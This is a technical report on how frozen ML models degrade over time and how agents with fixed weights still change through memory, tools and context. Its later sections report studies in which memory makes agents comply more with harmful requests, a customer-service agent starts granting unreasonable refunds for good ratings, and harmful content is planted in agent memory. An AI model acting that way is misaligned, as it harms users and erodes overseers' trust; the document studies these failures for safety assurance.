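In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested four common types of model on 32 datasets about weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. They chose datasets with no abrupt changes and models that worked well at first. They trained each model on one year of data and measured its error at a random later date, repeating this thousands of times. Accuracy declined over time in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset.

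That percentage doesn't measure how severe the decline was, and the patterns varied a lot. Some models stayed accurate for years. One neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simple linear model stayed accurate on the same data. In other cases the typical error hardly changed but the worst errors grew, which an average would hide.

Hospitals provide some of the longest records. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used 409,307 visits to a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. When a child arrives, their model estimates the chance of admission, and the sum of these chances predicts how many beds the hospital will need that day. They trained the model on one year of visits and simulated the next five.

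The frozen model's predictions were off by an average of 2.7 beds a day in 2019 and 10.6 by 2024, at a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day. A version retrained every week was off by 1.8. Most of the decline in accuracy came after January 2022, when Western Australia had its first large wave of COVID-19.

The problem looked much smaller on AUROC, the standard measure of such models, which fell only from 0.852 to 0.799 for the frozen model. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random admitted patient higher than a random patient who goes home.

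A model can rank patients correctly and still get the number of beds wrong. Suppose it gives 100 children a 20% chance of admission and another 100 a 40% chance, so it predicts 60 admissions. If the true chances rise to 30% and 60%, about 90 children will need beds, although the model still ranks the two groups correctly. The model is no longer calibrated, meaning its percentages no longer match the actual admission rates.

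This matters because safety functions often act when a number crosses a fixed threshold. If a machine is set to stop at a risk of 50%, and the model estimates 40% when the risk is 60%, the machine keeps running.

In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026), Williams and several of the same colleagues found a similar pattern at a general hospital in Perth. They trained a model on visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 visits from the next six years. Its average AUROC was 0.875, slightly higher than its initial 0.860, but its bed predictions were wrong by an average of 7.4 beds a day, which monitoring AUROC alone would not have revealed.

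Calibration can also fail through overprediction. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* followed a frozen model that predicts severe tooth loss in US survey data. In 2016, the model predicted almost exactly the right number of cases. By 2024, only 79 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted, although its AUROC had fallen by little more than 0.01.

### When little changes

Freezing a model sometimes barely affects its performance. *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections* compared three ways of handling models trained on data from 2017 to 2021 to predict resistance to seven antibiotics: keeping them unchanged, retraining them from scratch with the 2022 data, and updating them incrementally. All three performed similarly in 2023 because resistance rates had been fairly stable and there was little new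 to learn.

Old data can also stay useful for a long time. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained separate models on each year of Hong Kong hospital data from 2008 to 2017 and tested them on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for the one trained on 2017 data. The best result, 0.881, came from the 2013 data. AUROC can stay high while calibration gets worse, as happened in Perth, so these figures alone don't prove that a 2008 model would have been good enough to use.

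The building study separates the benefit of more data from the benefit of adapting to change. Raisch and colleagues simulated single-family houses for five to seven years because no real dataset was long enough. Their best updating method did 28.1% better than a model tuned only once in houses where only the season changed. With renovations and changes of occupants, it did 34.9% better. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from data that the first model was not tuned on, and a developer could get some of that gain by collecting more data before freezing the model.

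### Frozen, retrained or continually updated

The children's hospital study also compared nine retraining intervals on the same five years of visits.

| Retraining interval | Average error in beds per day |
|---|---|
| One week | 2.57 |
| Two weeks | 2.61 |
| One month | 2.73 |
| Two months | 2.88 |
| Three months | 3.69 |
| Six months | 3.53 |
| One year | 4.08 |
| Two years | 3.94 |
| Three years | 5.86 |
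| Never | 7.69 |

Monthly retraining was about as good as weekly, and retraining once a year still removed almost half of the frozen model's error. More frequent retraining wasn't always better, since retraining every six months beat every three, and every two years beat every year. The three-month interval had a slightly lower median error than the six-month one, so its higher average came from some weeks with very large errors. The schedule may have missed an important change by a few weeks, or one of the retrained versions may have been poor.

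At the general hospital, the average error was 4.5 beds with quarterly retraining and 4.0 with half-yearly retraining, a difference that could easily be chance. Errors grew over the six years even with retraining. Williams and colleagues suggest this was because they retrained on all past data each time, so recent changes had little influence.

Retraining also failed to stop the decline in a study of fraud detection, *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026). The study measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more fraud and raises fewer false alarms. The frozen model's F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four periods. Retrained models scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher, but each then declined too.

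Unlike these studies, *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) tested models that learned from every case as it arrived. It used 3,933 simulated runs on artificial data, network attacks and loan defaults. Midway through each run, the correct answers changed suddenly, gradually or back and forth. Between retrainings, some models stayed frozen while others adjusted their weights after every example.

Full retraining made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons when the model was adjusted after every example. Without that adjustment, the choice of retraining policy changed accuracy after the drift by 15 to 55 percentage points. These results are the strongest evidence here for learning in service.

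However, Dasari used a simple linear model and gave it the correct answer immediately after each prediction. The pressure alarm in the first section never received a correct answer, and a safety function may go months without one. Dasari also counted every error equally, so the results don't show whether a model that kept learning would have forgotten a rare emergency.

When the change was sudden or gradual, retraining the frozen models at fixed intervals worked better than retraining them only after a sign of trouble. The difference was about 9 to 16 points on the artificial data. A rule that retrained whenever recent errors passed a threshold used most of its retraining allowance on random fluctuations before the real change. A statistical test for drift tended to miss gradual changes. These triggers worked better than fixed intervals only when conditions switched back and forth.

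Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, reached the opposite conclusion with data from seven Toronto hospitals. Updating their model when they detected drift worked better than updating at fixed intervals, and better than leaving it frozen during the pandemic. The two results probably differ because the triggers for updating need careful tuning. Subasri and colleagues tuned theirs for one task and warn that the settings may not suit another.

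Delays can also disrupt a fixed retraining schedule. In Dasari's simulation, a model might be scheduled to retrain every 500 steps even though each retraining took 520. The next retraining came due before the last one had finished, so the system skipped it and retrained only every 1,000 steps. A manufacturer with a monthly schedule and a five-week approval process would have the same problem.

### When updating makes things worse

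Subasri and colleagues also found that updating sometimes did harm. Training for longer at each update led to catastrophic forgetting and overfitting, where a model learns accidental details of its training data. As they fine-tuned the model on more data from community hospitals, it performed steadily worse at university hospitals. A fleet that learned mostly from one kind of site could deteriorate at others in the same way.

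If a model's warnings prevent harm, retraining it on the resulting records can make it underestimate risk. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a program that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Suppose it predicts a 60% risk for each of 100 patients. Without treatment, 60 of them would deteriorate, but doctors respond to the warnings and only 20 patients deteriorate. In the hospital's records, such patients now appear to have a 20% risk. A model retrained on these records would stop warning about them, and doctors might stop treating them in time.

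The same records can make a good frozen model look bad. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* reports a simulation in which doctors acted on a model's warnings and prevented the predicted harm. The model's measured AUROC fell substantially, although the model still predicted untreated risk as well as before. A manufacturer that mistook the drop for drift might replace a model that worked.

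An industrial alarm has the same problem if operators lower the pressure each time it sounds. No vessel bursts, so a learner that treats every alarm without an accident as false will raise the alarm threshold. To avoid this, the developer has to record what the operators did and estimate what would have happened otherwise. According to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, methods for separating the effect of operators' actions from real drift still need research.

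### How often to release a new version

The best interval between releases depends on how fast the old version deteriorates and how much harm a new one might do. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats this as a trade-off between the cost of retraining and the cost of mistakes.

In a simple version of the trade-off, a new model starts with no harm from drift, and the harm per month then grows by d for each month since release. Each release also brings an expected harm r, for example from negative flips. Over an interval of T months, drift does a total harm of dT²/2. Adding r and dividing by T gives the average harm per month:

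dT/2 + r/T

Longer intervals increase the first term and reduce the second. The sum is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at:

T = √(2r/d)

With d = 0.2 and r = 0.4, the best interval is two months. These numbers are illustrative, and the units could be injuries, damaged machines or any other measure of harm.

| Interval | Harm from drift per month | Harm from releases per month | Total |
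|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.003 | 12 | 12 |
| One month | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Two months | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Four months | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| One year | 1.2 | 0.03 | 1.23 |

Halving or doubling the best interval adds only a quarter to the harm, but updating far more often adds much more. Since the best interval grows with the square root of r, daily updates would be best only if each one did 1/3,600 as much harm as in this example. Someone who wants a system to learn every day therefore has to show that a single update is extremely unlikely to go wrong. If drift were 100 times slower, the best interval would be 20 months.

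The formula leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- **Sudden change:** If someone speeds up a machine overnight, the harm jumps at once, and the next scheduled release could be almost two months away.
- **Delayed answers:** If correct answers take three months to arrive, each release starts three months out of date. This adds 0.6 to the monthly harm at any interval, so releasing more often can't remove it. A system that learned in service would have to wait for the same answers.
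- **Re-verification:** Testing and approving a release takes money and time. If this is worth 3.2 units of harm per release, r becomes 3.6 in effect and the best interval rises to six months.

The formula also assumes that every release restores the original accuracy, which didn't happen in the fraud study. And r isn't fixed, since a manufacturer can lower it by testing more thoroughly. *When to retrain a machine learning model* replaces the assumption of steady decline with a forecast of the model's performance, which the developer revises as new results come in.

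### Detecting drift before the answers arrive

The Toronto model predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks, so nobody can check a prediction straight away. Subasri and colleagues instead looked for changes in the model's outputs. They used a statistical test to compare its outputs for recent patients with those for earlier ones, using a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time.

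Suppose a model normally flags 5% of patients. Among 1,000 new patients, it should flag about 50, and the count would usually fall between 36 and 64 by chance. If it flags 80, something has probably changed, even though nobody yet knows which of the 80 warnings are right.

In Toronto, the researchers used the moving window to find a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19. They had missed it when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data. They found no shift when two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, so a change in equipment doesn't always affect the data enough to matter.

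A detected shift in the data may be harmless. Dasari considered using a set of credit card transactions in which 190 of 428 inputs had changed significantly, but found no consistent loss of accuracy. On the same data, the statistical test used its whole retraining allowance on false alarms in 51 of 54 configurations. Vela and colleagues likewise concluded that data drift alone can't show when a model needs retraining.

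Monitoring the inputs and outputs can also miss a dangerous change. In ISO/IEC's example, someone speeds up a machine, but the distance readings and the model's outputs stay the same. Engineers could catch this change by monitoring the machine's speed setting. To catch changes they can't anticipate, they could have someone check a small random sample of recent cases rather than wait for accidents to expose errors.

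*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* advises finding and fixing errors in the data supply, such as a change in medical codes, before retraining a model. If a loose wire makes a pressure sensor read low, for example, retraining on its readings would build the fault into the model.

Even real drift may need only a small correction. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive care in Silesia, found that 15 of 37 factors were associated with death differently in later years than in earlier ones. The changes partly cancelled out, so the model still ranked patients well, and its error was mainly in the overall level of risk. Re-estimating a single number, the baseline risk, can correct that error.

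*Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a similar result by Davis and colleagues, who followed a kidney injury model for six years. They monitored the model and updated it only when necessary. This approach required one full retraining and two recalibrations, and it gave better calibration than the alternatives they tested.

Recalibration is attractive for a certified system because much more of the old evidence remains valid. If engineers add the same amount to every score, the cases stay in the same order, and the engineers can work out exactly which ones cross a threshold. They would still have to approve the corrected version. ISO/IEC also mention models that estimate correction factors themselves when retraining isn't feasible, but an estimate that changes during operation reintroduces part of the problem that freezing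 was meant to avoid.

### What a frozen system can do about drift

A frozen safety system can't adapt when a monitor detects drift, but it can respond in ways that engineers tested beforehand. These responses are part of the approved baseline, so using them doesn't change it.

The mildest option is to restrict where or how the system operates, for example by slowing a robot down or, as Waymo did, keeping cars off roads at risk of flooding. A restriction can take effect the same day, but only if someone can describe the conditions to avoid.

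If nobody can, the system can hand over to a simple controller, as in the simplex architecture, or to a person. A person needs time to understand the situation, though. If a driver takes five seconds, a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 100 metres in that time. Drift can also affect a whole fleet at once. Ten remote operators may be enough for 1,000 vehicles on a normal day, but not on the first day of snow, when all of them need help.

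The last resort is for the system to stop, if it can do so safely. Even a safe stop has drawbacks, since a hospital without its bed predictions has to plan some other way.

The monitor has to be fast enough for the hazard. A 14-day window may suit planning beds or deciding when to retrain, but it is too slow to catch mud splashed on a camera. A camera system needs a check on each image, like the reconstruction error in the Navy prototype, and a response within a fraction of a second.

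## Is a system fixed when its weights are fixed?

Standards that call for a frozen model are based on the assumption that its behaviour will then stay within what engineers tested. This is reasonable for an image classifier, because one image does not affect the label given to the next, but less reasonable for an agent built on a language model, whose behaviour depends on text that can change every day.

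### How an agent changes without new weights

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next. For each request, a program around the model assembles text called the context, and the model calculates its answer from the weights and the context. The context contains the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and anything the program has fetched. If any of this text changes, the answer can change.

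| What changes | Example | Who usually changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Current context | A long conversation pushes out an early instruction | The user and the surrounding program |
| Memory kept between sessions | A note about how a past request turned out | The agent |
| Retrieved documents | A new edition of a repair manual | Whoever maintains the documents |
| Saved skills and instructions | A procedure the agent wrote after finishing a task | The agent |
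| Tools | A sensor database that starts to report in other units | Another team or company |

The first of these can happen within a single session. When the context fills up, the program typically replaces older parts with a summary. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) warns that the summary may drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting", even without an attacker. It also cites evidence that refusal rates shift by 30–70% once the context exceeds 100,000 tokens.

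A change to a tool can have the same effect without altering any of the agent's own files. Suppose an agent orders a repair when a pump vibrates at more than 7 millimetres per second. The company that runs the sensor database switches to inches per second, and a reading of 7.6 millimetres per second arrives as 0.3. The agent compares 0.3 with 7 and does not order a repair.

Agents can also write their own tools. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The agent could write a tool during the harmless first task and reuse it in the second, where security mattered. The agents behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases across eight models. Sometimes the tool had a flaw, and sometimes the tool was sound but the agent left out a check that the second task needed.

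### A maintenance agent with one note

Suppose a factory approves an agent that handles maintenance requests. Its memory is empty during the approval tests. In one test, the low-oil alarm on pump 4 sounds, and the agent correctly orders an inspection.

In the agent's first month of use, the low-oil alarm on pump 4 sounds six times. Each time, the agent orders an inspection and the technician finds a loose sensor cable. The agent stores a note: "The low-oil alarm on pump 4 is usually false." The technician then replaces the cable, but nobody tells the agent.

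Two months later the alarm sounds again. The program searches the memory, finds the note and adds it to the context. The agent closes the request without ordering an inspection, and the pump runs dry.

An investigator can calculate a hash of the weights, a short code that would almost certainly change if even one weight did. The hash is identical before and after. If the investigator repeats the approval test with an empty memory, the agent orders the inspection and passes again.

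The note was accurate when the agent wrote it, but it lacked a date and a condition, such as "until someone replaces the cable". *MemSecBench* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a memory system loses the time of a temporary instruction and the agent later treats it as a permanent rule. Even an accurate note might not justify skipping the check. If one alarm in ten is real and a ruined pump means 200 hours of work, skipping a one-hour inspection leads to 20 hours of work on average.

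To reproduce the agent's later behaviour, the factory would need a much longer record than the hash. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes repeating a test with the model version, configuration, tools and initial memory all held fixed. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) would also record the inputs to every summary and the version of the program that wrote it. For the maintenance agent, a full record would contain:

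- the weights, the surrounding program and its settings, including any random numbers;
- the standing instructions, and any instructions or skills the agent had saved;
- the whole memory at that moment, with the date and origin of each note;
- the search query, the version of the search program and the notes it returned;
- any documents the agent retrieved, in the edition then in use;
- each tool's version, description and response;
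- the request, the conversation and any summary of it.

As a shortcut, saving the exact context that the model received would usually be enough to reproduce the answer, apart from rounding differences, which can also affect a replay of learning. But it wouldn't show how the note got into the context. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent designed so that people can reconstruct its decisions from logs. Its developers ran it for 23 days and acknowledge that their evidence is limited.

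### Agents that improve through memory alone

Developers add memory because it can make an agent much better. *Learning on the Job* tested this on 97 simulated bank-customer tasks, with four attempts at each. All the agents could search about 700 policy documents. Some could also store rules after each attempt, in the form "when this happens, do that".

Mistral Large, a model with downloadable weights, succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without memory. It reached 10.3% when told only whether each attempt had succeeded, and 17.0% when also given the correct actions after a failure. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, rose from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections.

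On the first attempt, memory made no clear difference. Mistral Large solved six tasks without memory and nine with an empty memory. By the fourth attempt, the agent that received corrections solved 23. Its weights had never changed, but an assessor who had tested it only with an empty memory would have underestimated what it could do later.

The researchers work for the company that sells the memory system, and they ran each condition once. The agent also faced the same tasks repeatedly, so the results give little evidence of how it would perform on new kinds of task.

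*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent that simply accumulated lessons improved at first, but later performed worse than an agent with no memory. The paper's method, which merges overlapping lessons and states when each one applies, improved performance on three benchmarks.

But merging can also lower accuracy. In an experiment in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), accuracy was 43.2% when a model kept rewriting its stored lessons, 50.0% when it could only add new ones, and 76.6% when it kept the raw records. The disagreement may come from how carefully each method selects what to merge. Raw records also show an assessor what happened.

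### When memory makes agents less safe

An agent can become less safe even if everything in its memory comes from harmless tasks. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents based on seven models collect experience from ordinary web and household tasks, then measured how often they complied with harmful requests. Compliance rose for every model on all three benchmarks. On one set of web tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

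To test whether the longer context was the cause, Zhao and colleagues replaced the stored experience with extra system instructions of the same length. In this second experiment, GPT-4o complied with 37% of the harmful web requests at the start, 51% with the stored experience and 38% with the extra instructions. The increase therefore seems to come from the content of the memories, most of which describe how to get something done and few of which describe when to stop.

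Adding memories of refusals reduced the problem, but the agents then refused some harmless requests as well.

Shao and colleagues found a larger effect in a programming agent. Before it had any memory, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. After three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, with the lessons from those tasks in its context, it refused 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised this to 66.9%.

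The decline can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues tested an agent every ten rounds in a simulated customer-service job, and it stayed stable until round 60. Shortly before that round, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to associate refunds with good ratings. This was one agent tested on ten questions, so the result shows that a single event can be enough to cause a decline, but not how often this happens.

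Unsafe answers may increase over time because the requests become more difficult, so an increase alone doesn't prove that memory is the cause. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example using a real mailbox from Enron, an energy company that was approaching collapse. Violations accumulated both with and without memory as the emails became more sensitive.

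They therefore kept the questions fixed and changed only the memory. After every 200 interactions they made a read-only copy, asked it the same 40 questions, and compared the answers with those of an agent without memory. They attributed an unsafe answer to the memory only if the agent without memory answered safely and the unsafe content came from something stored. For example, an assistant at a medical practice might use one patient's records when answering another patient.

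Violations generally increased as the memory grew. In simulated medical and university offices, violation rates reached about 30–50% for designs that searched widely through old material, but often stayed at 10–20% for a design that used only recent entries. These rates overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the researchers had chosen questions that caused trouble in a pilot. With randomly chosen questions, the rates were lower but followed the same trend.

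Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that work directly on a user's computer and keep notes in text files. Each agent had saved a procedure that would expose passwords if followed carelessly. Adding up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated notes made exposure more likely in all seven combinations of model and program. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10% with one program and 30% with another, so testing a model in one program may not be enough to approve it for use in a different one.

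Someone may also deliberately put harmful content into an agent's memory, for instance through a message or document that the agent stores. *MemSecBench* tests whether this content stays in memory, whether the agent later acts on it, and whether anyone can remove it without losing useful notes. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an error in a fixed collection of documents affects one retrieval at a time, whereas errors in a memory that the agent rewrites can build on each other.

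### Is memory data or learning?

One view is that memory is ordinary data. *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that an agent with frozen weights doesn't learn in any machine-learning sense. If regulators describe it as learning, they may demand recertification when "in reality the system has not changed at all". Databases change constantly, and nobody recertifies the software each time. On this view, an assessor can approve the system for all the contents its memory is allowed to hold.

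The opposing view is that text which steers later behaviour counts as learning in service. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes a program's ordinary state from an agent's memory, which affects the agent's future decisions and commitments. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (2026) concludes that an agent in regulated equipment needs recertification after each round of learning if the lessons change its weights, prompt or in-context summary.

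Navigation databases partly support the first view. An aircraft's flight computer relies on a database of runways, routes and radio beacons, which airlines normally update every 28 days. The data affect how the aircraft behaves, and a wrong entry could send it towards a mountain, but nobody regards the updates as learning.

However, aviation controls how that data is produced. Under the FAA's *AC 20-153B* (2016), an organisation can get the agency to accept its process for handling aeronautical data. An earlier edition, the FAA's *Acceptance of Aeronautical Data Processes and Associated Databases* (2010), explains that applicants define the required data quality when they seek approval for equipment that depends on the data. Acceptance can be limited. In a letter to Boeing's data business, the FAA (2023) accepted the business's processing of navigation data but did not authorise it to supply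 that data directly to airlines for loading.

A runway's position also has a correct value that a surveyor can measure, and engineers have tested how the flight computer uses it. The maintenance agent's note has neither advantage. The agent wrote it from its own experience, nobody checked it, and its effect depends on how a neural network responds to the word "usually". If an aircraft added an entry to its own database saying that a runway was usually clear, storing it as data would reassure few people.

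Some memories are more like user settings. If a user asks for metric units, the agent could store this as a choice from a menu, and testers could try every option. Twenty on/off settings allow about a million combinations, which a computer may be able to test. But a 20-word note drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁸⁰ possible versions. Most would be nonsense, but no test programme could cover the rest.

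Aviation doesn't treat all such data alike either. *AC 20-153B* excludes configuration files, option switches and the parameter data items that DO-178C covers separately.

The first view therefore works if the memory is restricted enough. The maintenance agent could store only an alarm number, a date, a cause from a list of 12 and an expiry date. Engineers could then test what the agent does with each kind of entry. They would also have to test large numbers of entries together, because Zhao and colleagues found that retrieving more memories made an agent less safe, even when each memory was harmless.

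The second view is more convincing for free text that an agent writes and later follows. Writing the text changes no learned parameters, so it falls outside the strict definition of learning in service. But the main argument for excluding learning in service still applies, because experience has changed the agent's behaviour and nobody has checked the new behaviour before depending on it.

The EU AI Act's exception for changes planned in advance is hard to apply to such an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that nobody can measure a substantial modification without first defining which parts of the running state belong to the system.

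### What it costs to control memory

| Control | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No memory between sessions | The agent repeats old mistakes | The context, documents and tools can still change |
| Read-only approved memory | Someone must test and release each new version | Notes go out of date |
| Reviewed writes | Reviewers' time, and delay | Notes that look harmless can combine badly |
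| Versioned snapshots | Storage, and effort to find the right version | The harm comes before the rollback |
| Periodic reset | The agent loses useful lessons | It can deteriorate before the next reset |

Removing memory between sessions is the easiest control to verify. In the bank tasks, it would have eliminated more than half of Mistral Large's successes. For an agent that only answers simple questions, the loss might be negligible.

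A read-only memory is the equivalent of freeze-and-release. The developer collects lessons, tests a fixed set of them with the model and installs both as one version. *Learning on the Job* suggests this can keep much of the benefit. With a frozen memory built by Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts, more than with the memory it had built itself.

A read-only memory can still be unsafe, since Al-Tawaha and colleagues found their violations in read-only copies, but an assessor can test the same memory that people will use. A developer who replaces the model has to repeat those tests, because the new model may respond differently to the same notes. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) notes that deployed agents routinely have their models replaced, while the benchmarks it surveyed are based on the assumption that nothing changes during a run.

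Reviewed writes let the agent learn sooner, but if a group of agents writes 200 notes a day and each note takes three minutes to check, the review takes ten hours a day. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) adds that large collections of free text are hard to validate and can become inconsistent. A reviewer might also have approved the note about pump 4, since all six alarms had been false.

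Testing the agent with each proposed note would be a stronger check, but the tests must cover more than the task that produced the note. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) warns that many seemingly useful updates contain unsafe shortcuts or apply too broadly. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) proposes a measured gate for changes to agents that handle credit applications, and links it to the same exception in the EU AI Act. Its design has no way to monitor bias, which matters a great deal in lending.

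Snapshots help after something has gone wrong. In *ChronoMem*, Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) saved an agent's whole memory after every write and tested whether the agent could return to an earlier state. Telling it to ignore later information hardly worked. With one small model, answers scored 2.3% for agreement with the correct answers when the researchers gave this instruction, and 36.1% when they restored the old memory.

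Finding the right snapshot was harder. When users described the version they wanted in ordinary language, the program chose exactly the right one only 20.5% of the time on one benchmark, so a factory should identify versions by number. Su and colleagues' program also deletes later versions after a rollback, which would destroy evidence that an accident investigator needs. Restoring the memory also doesn't undo actions in the outside world, such as cancelling an inspection.

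Saving a full copy of the memory after every write can also take a lot of storage. If each write adds a kilobyte, the memory reaches only 10 megabytes after 10,000 writes, but the copies total about 50 gigabytes. Saving only the changes would take far less space.

A periodic reset returns the agent to the state that the assessor tested, so the original evidence applies again. Choosing the interval is difficult. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, compliance with harmful requests rose sharply early on and then stayed high, so an agent reset monthly might spend most of each month at that higher level.

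The reset also has to be complete. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, changed an agent's description of itself from cautious to decisive, let it build up memories, then restored the original description but kept the memories. Its score for decisiveness had risen from 2.0 to 7.0 and fell only to 5.4, so about two-thirds of the change remained. The experiment used only five tasks, with another model as the judge, but it is a reason to clear saved instructions and memory together.

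None of these controls covers the documents and tools that other people maintain. A manufacturer can keep approved copies of the documents and require fixed versions of the tools, but it would then miss corrections to either. It could at least check that live data, such as the vibration readings, has the right units and falls within the expected range before the agent receives it.

The factory could also take the most dangerous decision away from the agent. A run-time guard in ordinary software could order an inspection whenever the low-oil alarm sounds, and allow only a technician to cancel it. The agent could then keep any notes about pump 4 and use them to suggest where the technician should look first. This works because the alarm is a single signal with an obvious response. A free-text request, such as "the pump sounds odd today", has no such simple check.
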